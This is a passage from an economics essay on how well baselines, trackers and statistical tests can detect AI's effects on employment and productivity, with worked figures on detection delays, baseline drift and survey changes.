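Employment falls by 16% with an elasticity of 0.5 and by 1% with an elasticity of 2, but rises by 10% with an elasticity of 3. The technology is the same in all three cases, so an analyst who assumes an elasticity of 3 is assuming that AI creates jobs in insurance.

Huang's model extends the one in the robot study by letting firms choose whether to pay the fixed cost of adopting AI. The results below are for one additional AI-using firm per thousand. The local figures follow from the regression coefficients, and the national ones assume that AI makes the tasks it takes over 27% cheaper:

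| | Local estimate | National estimate from the model |
|---|---|---|
| Employment, in percentage points of the population | −0.75 | +0.14 |
| Wages | −1.8% | +1.0% |

In the formula, b is −0.75 and the model's g is +0.89, which is larger in size than the measured effect. If AI saves less, the estimated national effect on employment falls to as low as −0.20 points, so the assumed saving alone can determine whether the estimate shows a gain or a loss of jobs. Huang takes the 27% saving, which he acknowledges is at the upper end of available estimates, from experiments with generative AI but applies it to the years before 2022.

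The model also implies that one more AI-using firm per thousand raises national output by 5.5%, which is implausible. The TFP gain from AI in mid-2026 was less than 0.4% according to the task formula, even though far more than one firm in a thousand was using AI. This may be partly because Huang sets the model's parameters to reproduce the local estimates exactly. If other changes in the same zones inflated those estimates, matching them requires assuming an unrealistically powerful technology, and the error carries over to the national results.

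Models are still useful for finding out which assumptions matter and for ruling out combinations of assumptions that don't fit other evidence. A good way to do this is to check the model against output, which it was not built to match. But a national figure from a model shouldn't be presented as if it were as precise as the local estimate, because the standard error of 3.1 on the coefficient does not include the uncertainty in g.

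### Jobs that appear after the losses

Spillovers also take time, and job losses can come before job gains. An insurer can stop replacing claims handlers who leave as soon as it has a tool that does their work. Someone who uses AI to start a business has to build a product and find customers before hiring anyone. Esposito and Zhang argue in *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) that early estimates of AI's effect on employment can therefore be too negative.

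Their historical evidence is from the spread of computers. From 1982 to 1998, new US firms created an average of 2.8 million jobs a year, while existing firms had a net loss of almost a million. By 1998, firms that had first hired someone in 1978 or later provided 42% of payroll jobs. This shows that new firms matter for employment, but not that computers caused the turnover, because new firms replace old ones in any period.

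A comparison of 84 industries comes closer to testing the argument. For each standard deviation of exposure to automation, these are the changes in employment since 1978, as a percentage of the industry's 1978 total:

| | By 1982 | By 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| Older firms | −5.0 (standard error 1.8) | −9.4 (6.6) |
| Newer firms | +0.8 (1.3) | +5.9 (7.2) |

The early losses at older firms are clear. The later gains at newer firms fit the argument, but the standard error is larger than the estimate, so the data are also compatible with no gain. Too many other things happened to these industries over 20 years to estimate the gains precisely.

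Esposito and Zhang then simulate an AI improvement that makes computing 50% more efficient and reduces the work needed to start a project. Total paid hours follow these paths:

| | Largest fall | Back to the starting level | After 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden improvement | −4.6%, immediately | year 3 | +0.3% |
| Improvement spread over about seven years | −0.2%, near year 4 | year 7 | +0.3% |

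Hours fall in the model because existing businesses need time to increase their sales. If they could expand immediately, a sudden improvement would lower hours by only 0.07%. Hours recover, but a sudden improvement also lowers real wages by 9% at first.

The sign of the long-run effect on hours again depends on an assumption about how people use higher incomes. If they choose more free time than in the main simulation, hours are still 0.5% lower after 15 years, even though people consume more. Part of the drop in hours would then reflect a benefit of AI, so it would be wrong to count it all as job losses.

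Actual payroll data can't yet confirm the slower path. Across 72 US industries, Esposito and Zhang find that businesses that already existed when ChatGPT came out had lost jobs equal to 13.6% of 2019 employment by early 2026. They had been losing jobs at least as fast before, and new establishments more than made up for those losses. An industry with AI exposure one standard deviation above average lost 1.1 percentage points more than an average one, with a standard error of 1.9. The simulation with gradual improvement predicts this result, but the data would look the same if AI had no effect.

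Esposito and Zhang cite two studies that found earlier signs of new activity, with the number of new businesses rising by 10 to 20% more in industries where AI is most useful to founders. These studies also compare industries, so they leave out g. If someone starts a software company instead of a restaurant, the comparison counts both the software industry's gain and the restaurant industry's loss.

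New work can also take years to reach the statistics. Official payroll figures leave out freelancers and founders who don't pay themselves a salary. Esposito and Zhang calculate what would happen if hours in new activities entered the records an average of one to three years late. In the gradual simulation, the true fall of 0.2% would look like a fall of 0.6 to 1.0%, and the recovery would appear up to five years late.

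The number of US businesses without employees rose by 1.56 million in 2024, while private payrolls grew by 0.89 million jobs. Most of these businesses are part-time and nobody knows how many exist because of AI, so they can't simply be added to the job total. Some owners may have started a business because they couldn't find a job, in which case the business is a result of displacement and only partly makes up for it.

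Esposito and Zhang propose tracking the balance with a single ratio:

net reinstatement ratio = paid hours in new activities / paid hours displaced from old ones

A ratio above 1 means that new activities use more paid labor than automation has removed. The denominator, displaced hours, requires a baseline because it consists of hours that people would otherwise have worked. For the United States between 1990 and 2018, a rough version based on job titles gives a ratio of 1.09 if shrinking occupations would otherwise have grown as fast as total employment, and 2.92 if they would have stayed the same size.

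## How soon each baseline could reveal a large change

If AI began to change the economy quickly, some baselines would show it within months and others only after a decade. Productivity and employment fluctuate even without AI, so anyone watching them has to decide how large a departure from the baseline counts as a signal. A lower threshold gives earlier warning but more false alarms.

US labor productivity shows how steep this trade-off is. In the official annual index, which FRED's *Private Nonfarm Business Sector* republishes, productivity grew by an average of 2.0% a year from 1988 to 2019, with a standard deviation of 1.27 points. If AI permanently raised average growth, these would be the chances that a single year's figure crosses each threshold, assuming the fluctuations follow a bell curve:

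| Alarm if growth exceeds | False alarm in a normal year | Detects a 1-point rise | Detects a 3-point rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.1% | 20% | 48% | 94% |
| 4.1% | 5% | 20% | 76% |
| 5.0% | 1% | 6% | 51% |

Someone who checks every year using the 5% threshold has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm in ten years. Growth exceeded 4.1% in four years between 1988 and 2020 (1992, 2002, 2009 and 2020), while the bell curve implies only one or two. All four came during a recession or the recovery from one, when companies often cut staff faster than output, so a recession is the most likely cause of a false alarm.

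### The smallest effect a test would usually find

The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true effect that a given dataset and test would usually find. "Usually" conventionally means 80% of the time, a probability known as the test's statistical power. For a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate:

minimum detectable effect = (1.645 + 0.842) × standard error ≈ 2.49 × standard error

An estimate must be at least 1.645 standard errors above the baseline to count as a signal. If the true effect is 0.842 standard errors above that threshold, 80% of estimates will exceed it.

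The standard error of average growth over several years is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of years. Rearranging the formula gives the time a test needs:

years = (2.49 × 1.27 / effect)²

It takes about ten years to confirm that growth has risen by 1 percentage point, but just over one year to confirm a rise of 3 points. The time required is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so an effect three times as large takes a ninth of the time to confirm.

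This calculation assumes that the old average is known exactly and that each year's growth is independent of the last. Neither is true, and relaxing the assumptions makes small effects much harder to detect:

| | Years to confirm 1 point | Years to confirm 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 10 | 1.1 |
| Standard deviation includes 2020–2024 (1.45 points) | 13 | 1.5 |
| Old average estimated from 32 years | 15 | 1.2 |
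| Old average estimated from 10 years | never | 1.3 |
| Neighboring years have similar growth (correlation of 0.38, as in 1988–2019) | 21 | 1.2 |

"Never" appears because an average of only ten years before AI's arrival is too uncertain, and more years of later data can't correct an error in that average.

The record since ChatGPT is still too short to show a moderate effect. According to FRED's *Nonfarm Business Sector*, productivity grew by 2.1% in 2023, 2.9% in 2024 and 2.3% in 2025. That average is about 0.4 percentage points above the 1988–2019 average, but the minimum detectable effect with three years of data is 1.8 points. These figures are compatible both with no AI effect and with one of more than a point a year.

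Gradual effects also take longer to detect than sudden ones. If AI added 0.5 points to productivity growth in its first year, 1 point in its second, 1.5 in its third and so on, the test would take about five years to detect the change. By then productivity would be 7.5% above its path without AI.

The same formula applies to comparisons between groups. The Danish central bank's analysis of annual company accounts had a minimum detectable effect of about 8%, so it would probably have missed the 6% decline found in the monthly wage records. For the new recruits in METR's second experiment with developers, the minimum detectable effect was about 15%, even before accounting for the tasks they held back.

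### Why a rolling baseline absorbs AI's effect

Many analysts re-estimate the normal trend whenever new data arrive. This keeps the baseline up to date, but it also includes data from the AI period in the estimate of growth without AI.

Suppose productivity grew by 1.5% a year until AI raised growth to 2.5%, and an analyst uses average growth over the previous ten years as the baseline. In the first year, growth exceeds the baseline by 1 point, which is AI's actual effect. By the sixth year, half of the ten-year window is from the AI period, so the baseline has risen to 2% and the gap is 0.5 points. In the eleventh year, the gap is zero, although AI still adds 1 point to growth every year.

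A rolling baseline can also hide an acceleration. If AI's contribution kept rising by 0.5 points a year, the gap would reach 2.75 points after ten years and stay there. The problem is worse for comparisons with the previous year. If AI eliminated 5% of an occupation's jobs in one month, the annual change would show the loss for a year and then return to normal, even though the jobs had not come back.

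### Why a frozen baseline becomes less credible

An analyst can prevent this by never updating the baseline after 2022. The gap then includes AI's whole effect, along with the effects of everything else that has changed since 2022. Whether waiting longer helps depends on how stable growth would have been without AI.

The table below shows how far actual productivity would typically stray from a baseline estimated from 32 years of data, even if AI had no effect. In one column, average growth without AI is constant, while in the other it drifts randomly, typically by 0.3 points a year and about 1.2 points over 16 years. That much drift is plausible, since average growth fell by about 1.5 points between 1995–2004 and the 2010s.

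| Years since the baseline was fixed | Gain if AI adds 1 point a year | Typical error, constant average | Typical error, drifting average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 4 | 4% | 2.7% | 3.2% |
| 8 | 8% | 4.0% | 5.9% |
| 16 | 16% | 6.2% | 13.2% |

The gain becomes detectable once it reaches about 2.5 times the typical error. With a constant average, this takes about 15 years. With a drifting average, the ratio of gain to error peaks at about 1.4 and then falls, so the gain would never become detectable. A gain of 3 points a year would be detectable within two years in both cases.

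Better methods of updating the baseline can speed up detection, but past changes in trend have often gone unnoticed for years. *The Slowdown in US Productivity Growth* (2016), a paper from the Reserve Bank of Australia, found that a slowdown of 0.3 percentage points in quarterly growth was hard to detect at the time, even though output per person would have been about 45% higher without it.

Estimates of the trend can change a decade or more later. *Data-Driven Learning About Trend Productivity Growth* (Goto, Jacobs and van Norden, 2025) traces how the US Congressional Budget Office revised its estimates of underlying TFP growth. Its early estimate for 1999 was 1.3%, but in 2021 it published figures of 2.6 to 2.7%. The estimate for 2010 rose from 1.2% to around 3%, and the estimate for 2008 fell from 1.2% to below zero. In the paper's own model, most changes in the estimated trend come from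 growth in later years, not from corrections to old data. Analysts can tell whether a year of fast growth is a fluctuation or the start of a new trend only after they have seen the years that follow.

Other data can help reveal a lasting change in productivity, because households and employers may respond to the change before the productivity data clearly show it. In *Tracking Productivity in Real Time*, Kahn and Rich therefore developed a model that adds variables such as consumption and pay. The model could detect past changes within a year or two. When the New York Fed published the study in 2006, the model still estimated strong trend growth despite weak recent data. But in the official series, growth had already slowed, from an average of 3.4% a year in 1998–2004 to 1.6% in 2005–2008.

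### Waiting for the data

Publication delays come on top of the time a test needs. They matter more when the technology is changing quickly. Kinniment and colleagues report that AI's time horizon on mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would take, that a model completes half the time. If that pace continued, the time horizon would grow by the following amounts while people waited for data:

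| Source | Age of the data at release | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau's biweekly business survey | less than 1 month | up to 1.2 times |
| Stanford's payroll study | about 6 weeks | 1.3 times |
| Quarterly Workforce Indicators, from unemployment insurance records | about 9 months | 6 times |
| Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey | about 2 years | 100 times |

The figures for the government sources' delays come from Goldschlag. By the time the Annual Business Survey reports how firms used AI, those firms may be using systems that can do entirely different work.

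The doubling time seems more reliable than the time horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. A systematic error in the human completion times could change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but that is only a little over four months of progress at the current pace.

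But AI's economic effects won't necessarily double every 3.6 months. A Federal Reserve note points out that time horizons measure what is technically feasible, not whether it is worth the cost of computing and of fitting AI into a company's systems. The share of US firms using AI rose from about 17% in November 2025 to 19.8% in early May 2026, according to Goldschlag and Digital Watch's *US Census Bureau reports higher AI adoption among larger firms*. At the current pace, the time horizon would have almost tripled over that period.

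The first release isn't always reliable either. On March 5, 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) reported that productivity had grown at an annual rate of 2.8% in the last quarter of 2025. Less than three weeks later, the figure was revised to 1.8%, according to Trading Economics' *United States Nonfarm Productivity QoQ*. The first figure would have triggered an alarm set at 2.5%, and the revision would have cancelled it.

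### A jump caused by a new question

Changes to survey questions can also cause false alarms. In November 2025, the Census Bureau broadened its question about AI use from production to any business function, and measured use rose from 10% to 17%. The Federal Reserve reports that adoption had risen by 3.9 percentage points in a year under the old wording, so the new wording raised measured use by almost as much as two years of growth.

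The St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026) explains why so many firms had answered no. Among firms in the European Union that use AI, only about 21% use it in production, while 35% use it for marketing and sales and 31% for organizing their business. An American company that used AI only to write advertisements could truthfully have answered no before November and yes afterwards.

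Comparing the old 10% with the 19.8% of May 2026 would suggest that adoption doubled in about seven months. Measured with the new wording alone, it rose by only a sixth. Statistical agencies could prevent such breaks by asking a random half of firms the old question and the other half the new one for a few months, which would show how to convert the old figures into new ones.

Even the new question may miss a lot of use. Based on the relationship between the two measures in Europe, the St. Louis Fed economists would have expected 34% of US firms to use AI for any purpose in early 2025. One possible reason for the difference is that the European survey lists eight specific technologies, which may remind firms of uses they would otherwise forget.

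### When almost everyone uses AI

Comparing AI users with non-users avoids much of the uncertainty about national trends, but it requires people or firms that don't use AI. Bonney and colleagues found that 18% of US firms used AI around the end of 2025, and that these firms employed 32% of workers. The comparison group is still large, but small firms are overrepresented in it.

Comparisons between firms that use AI and firms that don't become less precise as adoption spreads. With the same total number of firms, the standard error is about 1.7 times as large when 90% of them use AI as when half do, and five times as large when 99% do. Bias is a more serious problem, because the last firms to adopt may be unusual and are more likely to have lost customers to rivals that use AI.

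Researchers can compare heavy users with light users instead, but the measured gap may shrink while AI's effect grows. Suppose half of all firms use AI for 80% of their tasks and the rest don't use it, and that using AI for every task would raise output by 5%. The gap between the groups is 4%, and AI raises average output by 2%. Later, the heavy users use AI for all their tasks and the light users for 80%. Better models have also increased the gain from full use to 15%. The gap has fallen to 3%, but AI now raises average output by 13.5%.

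### What a sudden effect would look like

The methods would fail in different ways during a sudden change:

| Method | Age of data | A sudden AI effect would appear as | Likeliest false alarm | Likeliest miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment in the national accounts | 1–2 months | A jump in spending on equipment and software | Companies buying early to avoid tariffs | Gains from using AI instead of building it |
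| Task models | Months to years | More tasks affected and larger savings | Time savings that don't raise output | Uses that no task list includes |
| Productivity trends | About 2 months, then years of revisions | Several quarters of very fast growth | A recession or recovery | A gradual effect |
| Exposed and less-exposed occupations | 1–2 months for payrolls | Falling employment in exposed jobs relative to others | A slump in office hiring | Effects shared by all occupations |
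| Synthetic control | Months | A gap after years of close matching | A new shock that hits the donors differently | AI reaching the donors |
| Staggered rollouts | Months | A change soon after each group gets AI | Companies adopting just before they would have changed anyway | Effects that appear after everyone has AI |
| Adopters and non-adopters | About 9 months for official job records | A change in hiring after adoption | Growing firms adopting first | Firms that cut hiring before they adopt |
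| Randomized trials | Months | Much faster work with AI | Faster work on unimportant tasks | Tasks people refuse to do without AI |
| Executive surveys | Months | More firms reporting effects | Managers blaming AI for ordinary layoffs | Jobs that firms never advertised |
| Local labor markets | About 9 months for detailed records | Job losses in exposed areas | A slump in a local industry | Lower prices and new jobs elsewhere |

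No single row can reliably reveal a large change, but some combinations are informative. A recession could raise productivity and reduce office employment, but it wouldn't make randomized trials show larger time savings. For all three to indicate a large change falsely, several unrelated errors would have to happen at once.

### What current trackers can see

The Budget Lab at Yale regularly checks whether the mix of occupations is changing unusually fast. Its October 14, 2026, analysis found no connection between AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). Shifts in the occupational mix hadn't clearly followed AI's arrival either. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* explains the reasoning behind the measure: if AI were automating jobs on a large scale, fewer people would work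 in the occupations most at risk.

A standard index of such changes adds up how much each occupation's share of employment has risen or fallen:

change in mix = ½ × sum over occupations of |share now − share at the start|

An index of 5% means that 5% of workers would have to change occupation to restore the original mix. The index should detect mass displacement from a few large occupations, but it can miss a change among beginners. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) report that 22-to-25-year-olds held 7.4% of jobs in their payroll sample in November 2022. In the payroll study, 57% of this age group worked in the more exposed occupations. The 19% shortfall there therefore amounts to about 0.8% of all jobs (7.4% × 57% × 19%) and would raise the index by at most 0.8 points. If employers hired older people into the same occupations instead, the shortfall wouldn't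 raise the index at all. Sampling errors also push the index up, even if nothing has changed, because the formula counts every difference as positive.

Stanford's Canaries Dashboard, run with ADP, is better suited to finding such changes. It covers 25,000 firms and more than 730 occupations, and separates workers by age. Among workers of all ages, employment in the most exposed occupations has grown by 1.1% a year since ChatGPT's release, compared with 2.0% in the least exposed. Like the payroll study, the dashboard leaves out new companies. Its summary chart also shows changes over the previous year, which are useful for spotting a new decline but not for measuring the total change since 2022.

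Figures in monthly trackers can change quickly for reasons that may have little to do with AI. In Revelio Labs' *AI Labor Market Tracker* (2026), the gap in job advertisements between the most and least exposed occupations narrowed from 40% in July to 29% in September, so a reader who saw only one month's figure would have had a very different impression depending on the month.

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) also looks for signs of explosive growth, using 12 indicators that include productivity growth, interest rates and electricity generation. For each, the lab fits a statistical model to data up to 2019 and simulates the range of values that would have been normal afterwards. An indicator shows mild evidence of transformation if its average over the latest year is above the 80th percentile of that range, and strong evidence if it is at or above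 the 95th. On July 1, 2026, six indicators were neutral, four showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence.

Publishing the thresholds makes it harder to reinterpret the data later, but even without AI, one indicator in five should be above the 80th percentile, or two to three out of 12. The lab centers its normal range on each indicator's 2010 level, instead of extending the trend, to make a long-lasting rise count as evidence. As a result, an indicator that climbed steadily from 2010 to 2019 can look abnormal without any contribution from generative AI. Both indicators with strong evidence, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in companies' assets, were already rising.

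The neutral rating for productivity is weak evidence against a moderate effect. If annual growth varies as much as it did before 2020, it must be more than a percentage point above the center of the range to count as mild evidence, and about two points above to count as strong evidence. The tracker could reveal explosive growth fairly soon, but AI could add half a point to annual growth without changing the rating.

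### Proposals for earlier detection

Better records are the most practical improvement. Goldschlag proposes linking the Census Bureau's surveys of AI use to the employment records behind the Quarterly Workforce Indicators. Researchers could then follow hiring at firms that use AI, instead of inferring AI's effect from how exposed each occupation is. He also suggests adding workers' occupations to the employment records, which the Census Bureau could take from tax returns or state unemployment insurance systems. Washington state already requires employers to report occupations.

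The government could reduce the delay by adding records from the National Directory of New Hires. Employers have to report each new hire within 20 days, and states forward the reports at least twice a month. Hiring data would also show a change before total employment does. Suppose a company with 100 employees normally replaces 20 a year and then cuts its hiring in half. Hires fall by 50% immediately, but total employment falls by less than 1% in the first month and takes a year to fall by 10%.

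Linked records would still have the usual selection problem, though the Census Bureau's latest supplement could help a little. *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (Grundy and Breaux, 2026) describes the supplement's questions, which cover AI use in 15 business functions and non-users' reasons for not using AI. A firm waiting for legal approval is probably a better baseline than one whose work AI can't do.

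Agreeing on staggered access in advance would deal with selection more directly. A large employer or government agency that can't train everyone at once could draw lots to decide which offices get a new system first, and publish the schedule before anyone starts. This adds little burden if the rollout would have been gradual anyway. But the comparison lasts only until the last office gets access, so it suits measuring productivity better than slow changes in employment. During a six-month wait, the time horizon could triple, in which case later offices would receive a much more capable system than earlier ones did.

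Preserved comparison groups would last longer. A company could randomly choose a small group to keep working without AI, or with an older version, for several years. Suppose it has 10,000 employees whose output has a standard deviation of 30%. A comparison group of 500 gives a minimum detectable effect of about 3.4%, compared with 1.5% if half the workforce were in the group. A small group is enough to detect a large effect, and far fewer people have to give up AI.

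It is hard to maintain a group that works without AI. METR's developers avoided tasks they would have had to do without AI, and many employees already use chatbots their employers haven't provided. Giving the group an older model, as in METR's November pilot, would be easier but would measure only progress between models.

Published forecasts with thresholds need no comparison group, but forecasters have to specify how they will measure the result. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20% chance of it being below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of it being above about 40. Less than two months later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative because a new model had reached about 12 hours. By November, Kinniment and colleagues had reported time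 horizons of up to 27 hours, close to the original forecast, but they had switched to new, harder tasks, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

Economic forecasters should likewise specify the path without AI, which data release counts, and what happens if a survey question changes. They should also choose a question that the data can settle in time. Suppose one forecaster expects productivity growth to stay at 2% and another expects AI to raise it to 5%. If they compare average growth over the next two years with a threshold of 3.5%, the result will favor the wrong forecaster only about 5% of the time. If the second forecaster expects 3% instead, the best threshold is 2.5%, and the result will favor the wrong forecaster 29% of the time.
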